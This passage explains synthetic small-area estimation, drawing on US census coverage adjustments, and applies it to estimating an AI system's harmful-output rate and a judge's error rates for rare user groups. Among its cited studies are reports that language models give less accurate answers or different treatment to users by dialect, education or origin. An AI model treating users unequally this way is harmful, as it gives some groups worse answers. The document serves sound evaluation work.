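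In an invented example, a post-stratum has 10,000 omissions and 6,000 erroneous records, a net undercount of 4,000. One county has 1% of the people counted in the post-stratum but 3% of those whose households did not return a form. If unreturned forms are the surrogate for both kinds of error, the county's "true" figures are 300 omissions and 180 erroneous records, a net undercount of 120. The synthetic method distributes the 4,000 by census count, so it gives the county a net undercount of only 40.

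Griffin's populations use different surrogates. The errors below cover the 524 counties with more than 100,000 residents and include both synthetic bias and mistakes in the post-stratum totals.

| Population | Omissions distributed in proportion to | Erroneous records distributed in proportion to | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People whose records the Bureau did not have to make up | People with consistent age and birth date | 0.4% | 1.4% |
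| 2 | People whose records the Bureau did not have to make up | The same | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 3 | People with two or more answers filled in | People with consistent age and birth date | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| 4 | People whose household did not return the form | The same | 1.1% | 47.8% |

Populations 5 and 6 repeat populations 2 and 4 but distribute the error in the post-stratum totals differently. Their medians are almost identical, and the largest error in population 6 is 50.5%.

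The small errors in the first two populations are weaker evidence than they look, because the invented truth there is close to the synthetic estimate almost by construction. The surrogate in these populations is the number of people whose census records the Bureau did not have to make up. That includes nearly everyone in the census, so the surrogate closely follows the census count, which the synthetic method also uses to distribute its correction. Populations 3 and 4 instead use signs of counting problems as surrogates. In the median county, the bias from unequal coverage in these populations was 1.2 and 1.7 times the error in the post-stratum totals, respectively.

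The 47.8% is not a reliable estimate for a real county either. The surrogates' correlations with the coverage errors found by the survey were only 0.25 to 0.27, lower than Griffin wanted. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation. The choice of surrogate could also reverse the sign of a bias. The synthetic part of California's error was a shortfall of about 294,000 people in population 3 and an excess of about 63,000 in population 4. Oregon's estimate was too low in both, by about 900 people in population 3 and 154,000 in population 4. Griffin's exercise could not determine which population's results were closer to the truth.

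The decision whether to adjust rested partly on a loss function, a formula that totals the errors over many areas. The Bureau compared the raw count *C*ᵢ and the synthetic estimate *S*ᵢ with a target *T*ᵢ for each area:

$$D = \sum_i \frac{(C_i-T_i)^2-(S_i-T_i)^2}{C_i}$$

A positive *D* favours adjustment. The Bureau did not know the true populations, so it calculated the targets using the same synthetic assumption as the estimates it was testing against them. Griffin used the artificial populations to estimate how much this distorted *D*.

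In most cases the correction did not change the conclusion. For counties with up to 100,000 people, it strengthened the case for adjustment by 1% to 11%. For larger counties, it strengthened the case by 57% in population 4, even though that was the population with the 47.8% error. Adjustment usually changes a large county's count by only a few percent, so nearly all of that error must already have been in the raw count. The synthetic method reduced the total error across hundreds of counties but left one almost as wrong as before. Isaki and colleagues' counties also showed a good average result alongside a very bad local one.

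With Population 4, the correction did change which count the calculation favoured for two groups of towns and cities. It switched from the adjusted count to the raw count for those with 50,000 to 100,000 people, and from the raw count to the adjusted count for those above 100,000. The correction was negligible for calculations about an area's share of the population, which matter when a legislature divides a fixed number of seats or a fixed sum of money.

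### The decision in 2003

Griffin's results mostly favoured adjustment, but the Bureau decided in March 2003 not to adjust the base for its annual population estimates. About $200 billion a year in federal funds depended partly on those estimates. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Decision on Intercensal Population Estimates* (2003), adjustment might improve accuracy on average, but the Bureau could not be confident that it would do so in the individual areas for which it had to publish figures. The Bureau did not rely on the loss functions because they left out several biases that nobody could estimate, including synthetic bias.

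Synthetic bias was one of the Bureau's four main concerns. The Bureau also doubted its correction for people missing from both lists, could not explain a discrepancy with birth records in the number of young children, and considered its model of the remaining errors incomplete. It expected synthetic bias to matter most in places with fewer than 25,000 people, which made up 94% of the places for which it published estimates.

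An attempt to reduce the bias had added to the uncertainty. For its final revision, the Bureau used different post-strata for erroneous records and for omissions. Those for erroneous records took into account whether someone outside the household, such as a neighbour, had answered for it. This predicted erroneous records very well, but the Bureau could not readily use it for omissions. If households counted in this way also had unusual omission rates, correcting only for erroneous records could make the net figure less accurate.

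The U.S. Census Bureau could not tell whether the new classes had increased or reduced synthetic bias. The classes produced large estimated overcounts in some small places, and the Bureau questioned the most extreme ones. More than half of places with fewer than 1,000 people had an estimated overcount of at least 2%, compared with none of the 211 places with more than 100,000. An evaluator who adds a trait to the cells of an AI evaluation can have a similar problem if the trait is available for only part of the calculation.

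### State effects in the 2020 survey

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Recommendations Regarding the Use of the 2020 Post-Enumeration Survey Coverage Results* uses Washington, D.C., as its main example of how including state terms in the 2020 model changed the estimates. The city has many Black residents and many renters, two groups that the census has historically undercounted nationwide. The synthetic method therefore estimated an undercount for the city in 1990, 2000 and 2010, though not necessarily a statistically significant one. The national pattern was the same in 2020, but the model now had a term for the city, and the local evidence outweighed the national rates, producing an estimated overcount. The Bureau suggests that Black residents or renters in Washington may have responded to the census differently from those elsewhere.

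This case shows that the method could give a different answer once it no longer assumed that Washington was like the rest of the country. It does not prove that the census counted too many people in the city, because the estimated overcount was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The earlier undercounts may also have been right, since coverage in the city may have changed.

No state had a statistically significant error in 2010, but the U.S. Census Bureau (2022) found significant errors in fourteen states in 2020. Arkansas, Florida, Illinois, Mississippi, Tennessee and Texas had undercounts, while Delaware, Hawaii, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New York, Ohio, Rhode Island and Utah had overcounts. Chance alone could not easily explain fourteen, since we would expect only about five false alarms from 51 tests at a 10% significance level. Yet the national net error barely changed between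 the two censuses, from an overcount of 0.01% to an undercount of 0.24%, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census*.

A synthetic estimate is a weighted average of national rates, so it cannot lie outside their range and could hardly have produced some of these figures. Hawaii's overcount was 6.79%, while the largest significant overcount the Bureau reported nationally for a racial or ethnic group in 2020 was 2.62%, for Asians. Some narrower group, such as older Asian homeowners, may have had a higher national rate, but Hawaii's synthetic estimate could come close to 6.79% only if most of the state's residents belonged to such groups.

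The jump from none to fourteen may have causes other than the state terms. The U.S. Census Bureau also changed how it calculated the margins of error, and it cautions that a comparison with 2010 cannot be definitive. The pandemic disrupted both the census and the survey, whose main interviews moved from June to September. National differences between groups grew too. O'Hare points out in *2020 Census State Level Accuracy* that net errors were larger than in 2010 for Black, Hispanic, Asian and non-Hispanic white people and for American Indians on reservations. Since states have different mixes of these groups, a purely synthetic method would also have found larger differences between states in 2020. The survey results cannot be used to separate these causes or explain why any particular state had an error, as the Census Bureau notes.

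The state terms also made the estimates less precise. The Census Bureau drew its sample from 161,000 housing units, an average of just over 3,000 per state, and some states' figures had large sampling errors. Correcting a state's population with these figures could have introduced uncertainty larger than the correction itself. The Bureau had accepted noisier state figures to reduce bias, but it had too few interviews to do the same for counties.

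The U.S. Census Bureau published synthetic estimates for counties and places with at least 100,000 people in 2010, but published none in 2020. A team at the Bureau then spent 18 months looking for a way to use the survey to correct the base for the annual population estimates. The team considered the synthetic method for areas with few or no interviews, and in 2023 it recommended against any such correction. The Bureau concluded that county figures would have both synthetic bias and substantial sampling error, and that the resulting population estimates would be "unacceptably imprecise".

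A Bureau committee had reached a similar position after the 1990 census. It decided that adjustment would make the national population estimates more accurate but could not tell whether it would do the same for states and counties, so it advised against adjusting. For 2030, the 2023 team advised the Bureau to plan the sample and method for local correction from the start, and to explore whether administrative records could supply some of the missing evidence.

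## Where the error in a borrowed harmful-output rate comes from

A group's true harmful-output rate and its synthetic estimate are both sums over the same cells, so the difference between them splits exactly into parts with separate causes. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of the group's prompts that fall in cell *i*, and let *g*ᵢ be the model's harmful-output rate on those prompts. The group's true rate is

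$$R_g = \sum_i w_i\, g_i$$

The evaluator does not know *g*ᵢ and uses the cell's rate for all users instead. Call the true value of that common rate *r*ᵢ and the measured value *r̂*ᵢ. The evaluator may also have to estimate the group's shares, so let *ŵ*ᵢ be the shares that go into the calculation. The synthetic estimate is

$$S_g = \sum_i \hat w_i\, \hat r_i$$

Subtracting it from the true rate gives

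$$R_g - S_g = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i (g_i - r_i)}_{\text{different conduct within cells}} + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i (r_i - \hat r_i)}_{\text{sampling error in cell rates}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (w_i - \hat w_i)\,\hat r_i}_{\text{wrong cell shares}}$$

The model's conduct differs within a cell when it produces harmful output for the group more or less often than for users in general on prompts from that cell. If the evaluator has the right shares, the error from this difference is the synthetic bias.

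Judging more responses to other people's prompts reduces only the sampling error. Synthetic estimates are unpopular because a large bias can remain, according to *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes* (2020). To correct wrong cell shares, the evaluator needs more prompts from the group but only has to sort them by topic, not judge the responses. If the harmful-output rate within a cell differs between the group and other people, that error remains until the evaluator changes the cells or measures the group directly.

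### An example with two kinds of prompt

Suppose that 95% of all prompts are ordinary and receive a harmful response 0.05% of the time. The other 5% are sensitive and receive one 3% of the time. The aggregate rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.05\% + 0.05 \times 3\% \approx 0.20\%$$

A rare group sends sensitive prompts much more often, 30% of the time. Its synthetic estimate is

$$0.70 \times 0.05\% + 0.30 \times 3\% \approx 0.94\%$$

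Now suppose that the model fails this group on 9% of its sensitive prompts, and on ordinary prompts as rarely as it fails anyone. The true rate is

$$0.70 \times 0.05\% + 0.30 \times 9\% \approx 2.7\%$$

The aggregate rate is 2.54 percentage points too low for the group. Correcting for the prompt mix removes 0.74 points of that error, or 29%. It cannot remove the other 1.80 points, which arise because the model's failure rate on sensitive prompts is 6 points higher for the group, and these prompts make up 30% of the group's total (0.30 × 6 = 1.80).

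With 100,000 judged responses, the synthetic estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.79% to 1.08%, if we take the group's shares as known. With ten million, the interval narrows to 0.92% to 0.95%, still well below the true rate of 2.7%. Estimating the 30% share from a hundred of the group's prompts would add a typical error of 0.14 percentage points. Using a thousand prompts would reduce that error to 0.04 percentage points.

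A borrowed rate of 0.94% can also be too low by much more than it can be too high. The group's true rate cannot be below zero, so the borrowed rate can be at most 0.94 percentage points too high, but it could be too low by many times that amount.

### How much of the gap comes from the prompt mix

The 29% figure depends on whether we change the mix of prompts or the failure rate first. If we instead keep everyone's mix of prompts and first raise the model's failure rate on sensitive prompts from 3% to 9%, the aggregate rises by only 0.30 points, because sensitive prompts make up 5% of the total. Changing the mix afterwards then accounts for the other 2.24 points, or 88% of the gap.

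*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses a compromise, a shared mix that gives most weight to kinds of people common in both populations. Its example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where its training data came from, but only 61% of the time in Maryland. To find out why, the paper compares the model's errors in the two states on the shared mix. If a kind of person has frequency *p* in one population and *q* in the other, its weight is proportional to *pq*/(*p* + *q*). In the prompt example, the shared mix has 9.6% sensitive prompts.

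| Comparison | Points from the prompt mix | Points from conduct within cells |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 0.74 (29%) | 1.80 (71%) |
| Change the model's conduct first | 2.24 (88%) | 0.30 (12%) |
| Use the shared mix | 1.96 (77%) | 0.58 (23%) |

All three rows describe the same gap correctly. They differ because the group's larger share of sensitive prompts is multiplied by the model's higher failure rate on those prompts. An evaluator who borrows rates can only do the calculation that changes the mix first, because the other two require the group's own cell rates. So even if a diagnosis attributes 77% of the gap to the prompt mix, correcting for the mix may not close 77% of it.

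The distinction still matters for deciding what to do. Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting existing data when the new population has a larger share of the difficult cases already in that data. If the same recorded traits go with different outcomes in the new population, they suggest collecting new labelled data or finding additional traits that explain the change. When the new population contains cases that were rare or missing before, evaluators have to collect them.

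### Unequal rates under a well-behaved model

A model can fail more often for one group without treating that group differently. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor of a yes-or-no outcome will generally perform unequally across groups if the groups' data differ.

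A hypothetical model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within a month. Patients with a mild illness have a 10% chance of returning, and those with a severe illness have a 40% chance. Even with these exact chances, the model makes the fewest errors by predicting "no" for everyone, which is wrong for 10% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones. Its error rate is therefore 16% in a group where 20% of patients are severely ill, and 28% in a group where 60% are. The model applies the same rule to both groups, and no other rule based on the recorded information would do better.

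Pfohl and colleagues call this a covariate shift, meaning that the groups have different mixes of recorded traits but people with the same traits have the same chance of the outcome. If the model does not use group membership, the difference in mixes explains the whole difference in performance. A synthetic estimate for the second group would correctly give 28%.

The synthetic estimate would be wrong if something unrecorded also affected the outcome. Suppose the second group is small and its mildly ill patients often lack follow-up care, so their chance of returning rises to 25%. The model's error rate for the group becomes 34%, but the synthetic estimate stays close to 28% because most mildly ill patients are in other groups. Pfohl and colleagues call this kind of change an outcome shift. They find that matching recorded traits does not, in general, explain the resulting differences.

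A chatbot's harmful-output rate, like the performance of a model that predicts hospital visits, is an average over easier and harder cases. Even if the chatbot gave every user the same answers to the same prompts, its rate would be higher for people who send more sensitive prompts. If a group's sensitive prompts are also harder in ways the cells don't record, the group's rate will exceed the synthetic estimate.

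To measure the part that the mix leaves unexplained, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match the group's mix. They then subtract the reweighted result from the group's actual result:

$$T_a = (\text{group's own result}) - (\text{whole population's result, reweighted to the group's mix})$$

For the rare group in the prompt example, *T* is 2.7% − 0.94%, or 1.8 percentage points. If *T* were zero, the borrowed rate would be right, but the model could still be unsafe. Pfohl and colleagues point out that even a very poor model can produce a zero if it performs equally badly for everyone with the same traits.

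Tests of the method used data from the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether a person had public health insurance. Matching recorded traits explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups for income, but the differences generally remained for insurance. An evaluator who has found that a set of cells works for hate speech therefore cannot assume that it also works for advice about self-harm.

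### What the aggregate rate implies without any assumption

An aggregate rate sets some limit on a group's rate even if we assume nothing about how the model behaves. Let *a* be the group's share of all responses, *R* the aggregate rate and *R*ₒ the rate for everyone outside the group. Then

$$R = a R_g + (1-a) R_o$$

Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, call this the accounting identity. They use it to study how racial groups voted when only the total for each county is known. One equation cannot determine both *R*_g and *R*ₒ, but *R*ₒ cannot be negative, and so

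$$R_g \le \frac{R}{a}$$

The group's rate is highest when every harmful response went to the group. For an aggregate rate of 0.2%, the limits are:

| Group's share of responses | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0.2% or less | 100% |

The aggregate rate therefore does not limit how high the rate could be in a group that makes up less than 0.2% of the data. If a group received one in a thousand of the responses and all of them were harmful, it would still account for only half of the aggregate rate. The group's rate could also be zero, as long as there are enough other users to account for all the failures.

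Duncan and Davis introduced limits of this kind in 1953. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) extends them from yes-or-no outcomes to any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a severity score, and proves that they are sharp, meaning that no narrower limits follow from the totals alone. Publishing the aggregate rate separately for ordinary and sensitive prompts would not help much. If the group makes up 1% of responses in the earlier example, its limits are 6.8% for ordinary prompts and 50% for sensitive ones. Weighting these by the group's mix of prompts again gives about 20%.

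Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, look for the worst average result among all subpopulations above a chosen size, rather than the result for a named group. If the subpopulation can be any set of responses, its worst possible harmful-output rate is again the aggregate rate divided by its share of the responses. They also calculate the smallest size at which even the worst subpopulation has an acceptable result. If the highest acceptable rate were 1%, an aggregate rate of 0.2% would show that every group with at least 20% of the responses is within that limit, but it would not show this for any smaller group.

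Li and colleagues can obtain lower figures by considering only subpopulations that differ in recorded attributes. In the example with two kinds of prompt, the worst tenth of traffic would then contain all the sensitive prompts and an equal number of ordinary ones, and its rate would be 1.5% instead of 2%. But the 1.5% limit holds for a real group only if the group's rate depends only on the kind of prompt, which is the synthetic assumption again.

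Even a few direct observations usually give a better limit than the aggregate rate does. In the running example, the group's hundred clean responses gave an upper bound of 3%, while the aggregate rate gives a limit of 100%. For a group with *n* responses, none of them harmful, the direct bound is 3/*n*, and the limit from the aggregate is the total number of harmful responses in the evaluation divided by *n*. The direct bound is therefore lower whenever the whole evaluation contains more than three harmful responses. The limit from the aggregate is mainly useful to outsiders who know the published rate and the group's share but cannot see the individual results.

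An outsider with aggregate rates from several products might try to estimate the group's rate by extrapolation. Suppose the harmful-output rate is 0.4% in a product where the group accounts for 10% of responses and 0.8% in one where it accounts for 30%. A straight line through these points reaches 2.2% at a share of 100%. Treating 2.2% as the group's rate assumes that the group's rate is the same in both products, and that everyone else's is too. But the second product might attract harder questions from all its users. The group's rate could then be 0.4% in the first product and 0.8% in the second, the same as everyone else's.

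Kuriwaki and McCartan use the 1968 presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist, to show how badly this can go wrong. In North Carolina he did best in counties with many Black residents, so someone fitting a line through the county results would conclude that Black voters favoured him. But in a survey of the election, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. White voters had supported him more strongly where more Black people lived. Kuriwaki and McCartan also tested more elaborate methods on voting data where they knew the true answer, and all tended to exaggerate the differences between racial groups.

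### Conditions for borrowing a rate

Researchers who borrow data from other places to estimate public opinion need similar assumptions. *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) names two, selection ignorability and area ignorability. The first means roughly that people who answered the poll resemble those who did not, and the second that people with the same recorded traits hold similar opinions wherever they live. For a harmful-output rate, we can separate five conditions.

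The synthetic estimate assumes that **the cells capture what drives failure**. Suppose the sensitive prompts in the earlier example come either early or late in a conversation, and the model fails on 2% of the early ones and 12% of the late ones. Across all users, 90% of these prompts come early, so the cell's rate is 3%. In the rare group, 70% come late, so its rate is 9%, even though the model's early and late failure rates are the same for every group. Splitting the cell into early and late prompts would raise the synthetic estimate from 0.94% to the correct 2.7%.

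The split would raise the standard error of the synthetic estimate from 0.07 to about 0.3 points, because only 500 of the 100,000 judged responses would be in the cell for late sensitive prompts. The Census Bureau faced the same trade-off between bias and standard error with its post-strata. The split is clearly worthwhile in this example because it removes a bias of 1.8 points, but an evaluator rarely knows in advance which trait to split on to remove such a bias.

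Prompts with identical test results can differ greatly in risk. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports on 4,923 prompts to which a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had given no unsafe response in five attempts. With up to 150 attempts, 16% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe response. A score based on the prompts' text predicted which ones were risky, and 41% of the highest-scoring tenth eventually produced a failure. These percentages count every prompt that failed at least once, so they are much higher than the harmful-output rate. But they show that a cell of prompts with clean results can contain an identifiable riskier subset, and a rare group's prompts may be concentrated there.

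Recorded demographic traits can't safely stand in for the causes of failure, as the differences within census post-strata showed. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) finds that visible differences in mix can help predict the size of the differences that remain after matching, so they may serve as a warning sign. The rare group in the example sends sensitive prompts six times as often as users in general, so there is reason to suspect that its sensitive prompts are unusual too.

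**Borrowing a rate assumes that the model does not respond to signs of group membership beyond the cell.** But a user's dialect, names or details of daily life can reveal their group, and the model may answer the same question differently as a result. Pfohl and colleagues show that when an imperfect model uses group membership, its performance can differ between groups even if people with the same recorded traits have the same outcomes.

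Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested for such responses in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote matched conversations that differed only in whether the user hinted at their race, gender or age, and asked five models to recommend films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White changed none. Film recommendations are not harmful outputs, but *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) finds a related effect on safety. Editing a model's internal representation of the user's intent made the model more or less likely to refuse the same harmful request. Editing unrelated user traits did not, so a model can respond to some signs of group membership without becoming less safe.

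Some groups already appear to receive worse answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found that accuracy, truthfulness and refusals varied with users' English proficiency, education and country of origin. The result also depends on how the evaluator signals group membership. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group led to different average outcomes. A test that signals membership with a name may therefore miss how the model responds to dialect.

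Reweighting assumes that the group's prompts within each cell resemble the evaluated ones. If they don't, splitting the cell can help, but only if the evaluation contains enough prompts of each kind. If the group sends prompts that barely occur in the evaluation, perhaps because they are in another language or come from a specialised product, no reweighting can recover the model's failure rate on them.

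The problem is worse when the evaluator borrows from a set of test prompts rather than real traffic. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. But Kaur's mathematical point applies to any mismatch, because if all of a model's failures are on prompts that the test almost never includes, the test can find no failures whatever the failure rate in use.

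The opposite extreme is a cell that contains only the group's own prompts. The rate for that cell is then simply a direct estimate.

**The same output may be more harmful to the group.** A general suggestion to eat less may be harmless to most people and dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money, without giving any information about the user. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for users with specific profiles. The generic ratings averaged about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, such as people with several financial, social or medical problems, the ratings fell to about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few vulnerabilities, they were 5 to 6.

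The models had not seen the profiles, so the drop came entirely from who would receive the answer. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against a large set of human ratings, and they caution against relying on the exact numbers. But if the ratings are even roughly right, an evaluator who knew the group's mix and the model's behavior perfectly could still underestimate harm by applying a standard meant for the average user. (Errors that a judge makes under a fixed standard are a separate problem.) Kempermann and colleagues also added up to five facts from the profiles to the prompts, but the difference between generic and specific ratings did not disappear.

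**The group's mix of cells is known.** *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends multiplying a model's failure rate in each category of harm by how common that category is in real conversations. This suits users as a whole, but a rare group needs its own frequencies. Using everyone's frequencies in the example would give 0.2% instead of 0.94%.

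The group's mix of prompts is hard to measure if its members are hard to recognise. Suppose an evaluator studies people with a certain illness and can identify only those who mention it. They are probably more likely than other members to ask about sensitive subjects. If 50% of their prompts are sensitive, compared with 30% for the whole group, the synthetic estimate rises from 0.94% to 1.5%. Collecting more prompts from the same people would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. The new estimate is closer to the true rate of 2.7%, but only because the error in the mix happens to offset part of the error in the model's rate on sensitive prompts.

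## Borrowing the error rate of the judge

The calculations so far assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. But judges make mistakes, and an evaluator who corrects for them often borrows a second time, by measuring how much harm the judge misses across all users and applying that figure to a small group. The Census Bureau similarly used national measurements of coverage to correct county counts. This second borrowing is easy to overlook because it can affect a direct estimate too. An evaluator with 10,000 responses from the group itself may still know the judge's error rates only from other people's responses.

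### The standard correction

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a judge that answers yes or no. Sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity (*Sp*) is the share of harmless responses that it lets through. Evaluators estimate both from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labelled as well as the judge. If the true harmful-output rate is *R*, the judge flags a share *F* of all responses:

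$$F = Se \times R + (1-Sp)(1-R)$$

The first term is the harm that the judge catches. The second is its false alarms, where 1 − *Sp* is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags. Solving for *R* gives

$$R = \frac{F-(1-Sp)}{Se-(1-Sp)}$$

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the judge would raise if every response were harmless. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the remainder to allow for missed harm. The denominator, Youden's *J*, is the rate at which the judge flags harmful responses minus the rate at which it flags harmless ones. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges.

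Suppose that 100 of a group's 10,000 responses are harmful. The judge catches 90% of harmful responses overall but only 45% in the group's language, and it never raises a false alarm. It flags 45 responses, and the correction with the borrowed sensitivity gives

$$\frac{0.45\%}{0.90} = 0.50\%$$

or 50 harmful responses. Dividing by the group's own sensitivity of 45% would give the correct 100. The borrowed correction has recovered only 5 of the 55 responses that the judge missed.

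Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error that remains however large the samples are. With a subscript *g* for the judge's accuracy on the group, it is

$$\text{error} = \frac{R\,(Se_g-Se)+(1-R)(Sp-Sp_g)}{J}$$

In the example this is 0.01 × (0.45 − 0.90) / 0.90, or −0.5 percentage points. Labelling more responses from other users makes the estimates of *Se* and *Sp* more precise but does not bring them closer to the group's values. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the same point about its own calibration data: a larger sample would narrow the interval, but the interval would still depend on the assumption that the error rates carry over.

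Borrowing a judge's sensitivity and specificity is reasonable if its verdict depends only on whether a response is harmful, because both are then the same for every group, even when the groups' harmful-output rates are very different. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the correction by varying how common positive cases were between the calibration set and the test set. The correction's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while another method, which calibrates the judge's scores, was off by up to 14 points.

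That test changed how common the cases were, but a judge's accuracy also depends on how difficult they are. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that assessed whether AI agents had completed web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. A judge with this weakness will do worse on a group whose conversations are unusually long, even if it is equally accurate across groups for conversations of the same length.

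### False alarms when harm is rare

At a harmful-output rate of 0.2%, a group's 10,000 responses include 20 harmful ones and 9,980 harmless ones. A tiny change in the share of harmless responses the judge flags can therefore affect the estimate as much as a large change in the share of harmful responses it catches. The table applies a borrowed sensitivity of 90% and a borrowed false-positive rate of 0.1% to four groups, all with a true rate of 0.2%.

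| Judge's accuracy in the group | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as overall | 18 | 10 | 0.20% |
| Sensitivity of 45% | 9 | 10 | 0.10% |
| False-positive rate of 0.3% | 18 | 30 | 0.42% |
| No false positives | 18 | 0 | 0.09% |

In the third row, a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the false positive rate raises the estimate by more than the true rate. In the last row, the judge is more accurate for the group than for everyone else, but the correction still removes more than half of the real harmful outputs from the estimate because it subtracts more false positives than the judge produced for that group.

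Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, analyse this problem for the image-sharing platform Pinterest. Every day the company samples what users saw, has a language model label it, and estimates the share of views that went to content violating a policy. If that share is θ, the relative error of the uncorrected figure is

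$$\frac{1-Sp}{\theta} - \bigl[(1-Se)+(1-Sp)\bigr]$$

If 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity (*Se*) of 90% give a measured share of 0.19%, which is 90% too high, and about half of the flagged views are false alarms. Missed violations can lower the measured share by at most 1 − *Se*, here 10% of the true share, while the relative error from false alarms keeps growing as violations become rarer. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling instructions to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum sensitivity.

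Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the labelling bias approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. It estimates the error rates on a random part of the same daily sample, because a labeller may do worse on risky or widely viewed content than on a convenient test set. But Dobi and colleagues summarise the labeller's errors in overall rates, while the dashboards also break results down by country and other segments. Correcting one country's figure would therefore mean borrowing the overall rates, which may not match the labeller's error rates for that country. Pinterest keeps its real violation and error rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large the resulting bias would be.

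A judge that looks accurate on common cases may be unreliable on rare ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two peer reviewers had made the same criticism, and corrected the results for a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At a harmful-output rate of 0.2%, a judge with those values would wrongly flag about 18 harmless responses for every harmful one it caught.

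Measuring the judge's accuracy within the group takes many human labels. If people check 300 of the group's harmless responses and the judge flagged none of them, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, five times the rate the evaluator wants to measure. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that missed harm is also hard to find, because people have to search through content the system did not flag. If one unflagged response in 1,000 is harmful, people would have to check about 25,000 of them to estimate that share with a standard error of a fifth of its value.

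### Differences between languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five moderation systems in eleven languages. Three were guard models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe prompts or responses. Evaluators also use guard models as judges. The test included implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. It also included harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to reject it. Some of the results for the two larger guard models are below.

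| Language | Implicit hate missed, Qwen3Guard 8B | Implicit hate missed, PolyGuard | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 63.5% |
| Polish | 18.6% | 2.9% | 31.1% | 63.9% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 15.9% | 28.7% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 77.1% | 40.0% | 19.9% | 56.7% |

Qwen3Guard's sensitivity is 91.4% in English and 36.6% in Arabic. If there were no false alarms, an evaluator who used the English sensitivity to correct an Arabic count would get 40% of the true number. For Hindi in Latin script, the corrected count would be 25% of the true number.

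A more capable judge didn't remove the differences between languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often each system ranked a hateful statement above a harmless one, where guessing would achieve 50%. The average across nine languages rose from 65% with the smallest Qwen3Guard to 81% with the 8B version, but Arabic rose only from 55% to 59% and Hindi stayed at 54%. Native speakers judged the same cases with balanced accuracies (averages of sensitivity and specificity) of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

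The test cases are synthetic and deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't describe ordinary traffic. The guard models also had to judge hate speech presented as a user's request, which is not their intended task. The three researchers have ties to a company that develops detection systems of the kind their argument favours, although they did not test its products. They checked whether chance could explain the differences between languages, which matters because the implicit hate in each language came from only about 20 templates. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the gap in missed hate between the best and worst languages was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. For both larger models, the gaps in false alarms were no larger than chance would produce. The evidence for unequal misses is therefore much stronger than that for unequal false alarms. However, a test of this size could not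 detect differences of a tenth of a percentage point, which would matter for rare harm.

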